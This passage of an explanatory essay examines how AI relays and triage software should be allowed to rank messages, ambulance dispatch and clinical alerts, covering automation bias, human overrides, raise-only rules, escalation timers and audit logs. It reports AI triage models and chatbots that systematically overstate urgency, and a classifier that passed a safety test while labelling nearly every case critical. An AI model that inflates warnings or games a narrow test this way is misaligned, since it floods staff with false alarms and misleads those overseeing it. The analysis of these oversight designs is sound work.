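Earthquake detection is the clearest case of a pattern that no single source could detect, because one phone cannot distinguish an earthquake from a knock on the table. Petrov also judged the warning from one kind of sensor by the fact that a second kind had detected nothing. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an AI agent that reviews readings from patients monitored at home. The agent based 20 of its escalations on a decline over several days that a single reading would not have revealed. It rated 105 of 467 readings as more urgent than human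 reviewers had, and 38 as less urgent. It rated 17 readings at least two levels higher than most of the reviewers had, and two physicians who re-examined those cases concluded that none was a true over-triage.

In the monitoring agent's case, such evidence supports letting a relay raise priorities or add information, but not lower priorities. Wider knowledge does sometimes justify a downgrade, as with spam, which a provider can recognise partly because the same message has reached a million other people.

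The argument from the recipient's wishes is strongest for someone like Siegler, who chose to let agents sort his own mail and bears most of the consequences. It is much weaker when the filter puts someone else at risk, because a recipient cannot accept a risk on behalf of, say, a patient who has never heard of the filter. An ambulance service may want fewer calls, but the caller has to wait. The Florida firm chose its own filter, and its client lost the appeal.

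### Whether a person in charge catches the mistakes

One compromise is to let software advise and a person decide, as Seattle's Fire Department does. But a person who can overrule the software may simply follow its advice, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the drop on those was about 28 points. But the comparison group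 received correct advice, so part of the gap may reflect missing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. The trial does not show that the doctors would have done better with no AI.

AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they are unsure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using film questions chosen so that the AI was usually wrong. In the first, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. When the advice appeared automatically and wrong answers cost money, the figures were 39% and 7%. Answering trivia for small sums is very different from handling an emergency call. But a dispatcher who is unsure can ask a colleague, and may not do so if an AI prompt has removed the doubt.

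The best evidence from real dispatchers comes from a Swedish study, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026). It covered 1,245 occasions when one ambulance was free and two or more lower-priority patients were waiting. On a random half of these occasions, the dispatcher saw which patient the software rated most at risk, then consulted the nurses and decided where to send the ambulance.

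| | Software's choice hidden | Software's choice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by later vital signs | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Ambulance went to the software's choice | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |

Sending the ambulance at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, so the improvement is worthwhile, but the result was barely statistically significant. Spangler and colleagues say that a different random seed in their handling of missing data could have put it on either side of the significance threshold.

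The software also showed how confident it was. It picked the sickest patient 78.5% of the time when its confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, yet the dispatchers followed it almost equally often, 81.7% and 80.3% of the time. They would have picked the sickest patient more often, 72.2% of the time, if they had always followed it. Deferring to the software did no harm on average, but the dispatchers did not know when to overrule it, so their freedom to do so was a poor check on its errors.

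Mishra and colleagues' car-price experiment suggests that such a check can work poorly. Participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice but also 28% of the correct advice. Suppose dispatchers received 1,000 prompts to divert callers, 20 of them wrong, and overrode them at the same rates. They would send ambulances to about eight of the 20 callers who needed one and to about 270 callers who didn't. Overriding the same number of prompts at random would send ambulances to five or six of the 20.

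Other research makes the problem look less severe. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Copenhagen's dispatchers also ignored many correct alerts. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments, since a classifier could hardly tell their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. However, the result would be the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot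 entirely.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. A faithful relay therefore has the same weakness, because the priority assigned by the source is also advice. Hogan's later dispatchers accepted her low priority without any prompt from software.

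Making the software easier to overrule should help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. In Seattle, accepting a prompt is the easier choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training staff on cases where the software is known to be wrong, and making sure that overruling it does not hurt the careers of people whose managers measure their speed.

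### Designs between the two

Designers have options between making a relay obey the source and letting it replace the source's judgement. They can limit what it may change, or add checks on its decisions.

| Rule for the relay | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add an opinion beside the source's label | Loss of the source's own judgement | People must weigh two opinions, and may just follow the software |
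| Raise priority but never lower it | Burying a message that the source marked urgent | More false alarms |
| Reorder but never remove | Permanent loss of a message | Very long waits at the bottom |
| Defer to a person when unsure | A guess from weak evidence | Staff time, and a wait for the person |
| Escalate when nobody responds | An emergency left unanswered | Extra alerts when staff are busiest |
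| Exempt named senders | Silencing a known hospital or school | No help for strangers, and a reason to fake a name |
| Log downgrades and check a sample | Errors that nobody discovers | Staff time, stored private messages, and no help for the first people harmed |

The Swedish trial most nearly tested the option of showing the relay's opinion beside the source's label. A dispatch centre could try to keep the two opinions more independent by asking the dispatcher to choose a patient before showing the software's choice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. The extra step takes time, so it suits a queue of stable patients better than a cardiac arrest.

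Reordering messages without removing any meets the end-to-end test, since the recipient can still find every message. But in a full inbox, a low-ranked message can be almost as hidden as a deleted one, as the queue calculation for the one-nurse clinic showed. The rule therefore also needs a maximum wait, which means some routine messages will eventually move ahead of more urgent ones.

Deferral works only if the relay leaves the decision to a person. The Swedish software marked its doubtful choices in orange, but dispatchers still followed four in five of them. A relay should probably not show its guess when its confidence is low. Spangler and colleagues estimated that the right patient would have come first 71.8% of the time if dispatchers' decisions had been used in the doubtful cases and the software's in the rest, almost as often as if dispatchers had always followed the software. But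 those dispatchers had seen the software's choice, so the figure does not show how well they would have judged without it.

Staff may also differ in how they react to software that sometimes stays silent. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) told participants that an AI advised selectively, then withheld its advice at random during a series of personal finance decisions. People who considered themselves expert became more willing to accept the advice they did get, while others tended to become less willing. On a ward, deferral might therefore make experienced nurses listen to the software more and new nurses listen to it less. Deferral also shifts work from the software to people, and a deferred alarm that waits silently for review, as could happen with the certified alarm filter, may be no better than a suppressed one.

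Escalation after a set time protects people whom the relay ranked too low. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026), a simulation of a busy outpatient department, recommends reassessing patients who wait longer than a limit set for their condition and having a senior nurse confirm every rating of critical or high. The nurse's check would catch false alarms, but the software also gave 24.6% of one group of 248 patients a lower urgency than the dataset's label. Most of these patients had mild complaints for which the lower rating was defensible, and the waiting limit would protect the rest.

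The timer should stop only when someone has acted, because staff can silence an alarm without treating the patient. Escalation can also worsen the overload that triggers it. If staff miss ten alerts in a busy hour and the system sends each one to two colleagues, 20 more alerts arrive when people are least able to answer them.

Exempting named senders from the filter is easy and predictable, and an owner can check the list. But the exemption fails without warning when a listed hospital changes its number. Identity checks matter most for exempt senders, because a fraudster who copies an exempt name bypasses the filter.

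### Why raise-only rules can bring alarm fatigue back

A rule that a relay may raise a message's priority but never lower it makes sense when priority is shown by a label or sound, because it stops the relay from downgrading anything a source marked urgent. A relay can't follow the rule in a ranked queue, because moving one message up moves others down.

Taken to its limit, the rule is useless. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language models on triage in Nigerian primary care, measures the tendency to escalate with an index:

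index = share of emergencies not called routine − share of routine cases called routine

A balanced model scores 0. A program that labels every case an emergency scores 1, the maximum, because it gets every emergency right and every routine case wrong.

Developers can approach that limit by accident if they test only for missed emergencies. Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, describes an attempt to build an urgency classifier for patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. The safety test measured only how many critical cases the model caught, so one version passed even though it labelled almost every less serious, urgent case as critical.

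Commercial chatbots also tend to overstate urgency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), they made 786 errors, rating the case too urgent in 763 and not urgent enough in 23. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more overall.

A relay that can raise a message's priority but not lower it can catch more emergencies while making the urgent label less reliable. Suppose a hospital team gets 1,000 messages a day, ten of them emergencies. Senders mark 20 messages urgent, including six of the emergencies. The relay then finds three of the other four emergencies, but it also wrongly raises 5% of the 976 routine messages not already marked urgent, or about 49. The team now sees 72 urgent messages, nine of which are emergencies, so the share that are emergencies has fallen from 30% to 12.5%.

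The relay still helps if the team keeps acting on urgent messages. It raises the number of emergencies labeled urgent from six to nine, so patients benefit unless the team's response rate falls by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. The hospital studies don't show such a steep fall from 52 extra messages a day, so one careful relay could well be worth having.

The trouble grows when several relays follow the same rule, because none of them can correct another's exaggeration. If each raises 5% of the routine messages that reach it unmarked, the share of those messages raised after n relays is:

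1 − 0.95ⁿ

After three relays, software has wrongly marked about 139 routine messages as urgent, and after ten, about 392. Even if the relays had found every emergency by then, only about one in 40 messages marked urgent would be a real emergency.

*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital and found that alert fatigue was the factor most strongly associated with an intention to override AI alerts. The survey asked about intentions only once, so it cannot show that fatigue caused them.

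A hospital could limit the damage by letting the relay escalate only the ten messages it judges most urgent each day. On most days that would keep the label meaningful. During an outbreak or after a major accident, there might be 30 real emergencies and the cap would hold some of them back, so staff would need a way to lift it. The hospital could also reduce a relay's allowance when staff find most of its escalations were needless, as Firebase does with apps that overuse high priority.

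### Checking what the relay downgraded

Of these designs, only logging measures missed emergencies directly, but a reviewer who reads a small sample of the log will find few of them. Suppose a relay downgrades 10,000 messages a month and ten of them are emergencies. A reviewer who reads 300 at random has about a one in four chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 2,600.

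Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as a mistake. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%. The lowest rate came from a study that may have counted only cases with a risk of harm, and another study did not report under-triage.

Random checks are the only way to estimate the overall error rate without bias. A clinic could find individual mistakes with less reading by reviewing the messages that scored just below the threshold and every downgraded message from a patient who went to an emergency department within the next few days.
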